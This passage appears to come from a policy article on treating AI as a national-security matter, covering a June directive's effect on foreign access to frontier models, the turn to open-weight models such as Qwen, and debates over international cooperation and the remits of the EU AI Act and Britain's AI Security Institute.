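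Hurel sees signs of this in the response to the June directive, which showed foreign users that they could lose a frontier model overnight. The directive strengthened European calls for home-grown AI, and she expects more countries to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Some of these countries would probably have wanted their own models anyway, but the directive gave them a stronger reason to.

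Some defenders of the security frame also favour international cooperation. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, calls for a national security agenda in which countries cooperate in overlapping circles. This would help allies share warnings and defences. It would do less for a poor country outside those circles, even though hackers could use its unpatched computers to attack the countries inside them.

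Komaitis makes an argument about where policy is heading but does not measure what security has already displaced. The European Union is a partial counterexample, since its AI Act covers both model theft and breaches of fundamental rights. Britain's decision to drop bias from the AI Security Institute's remit fits his argument better.
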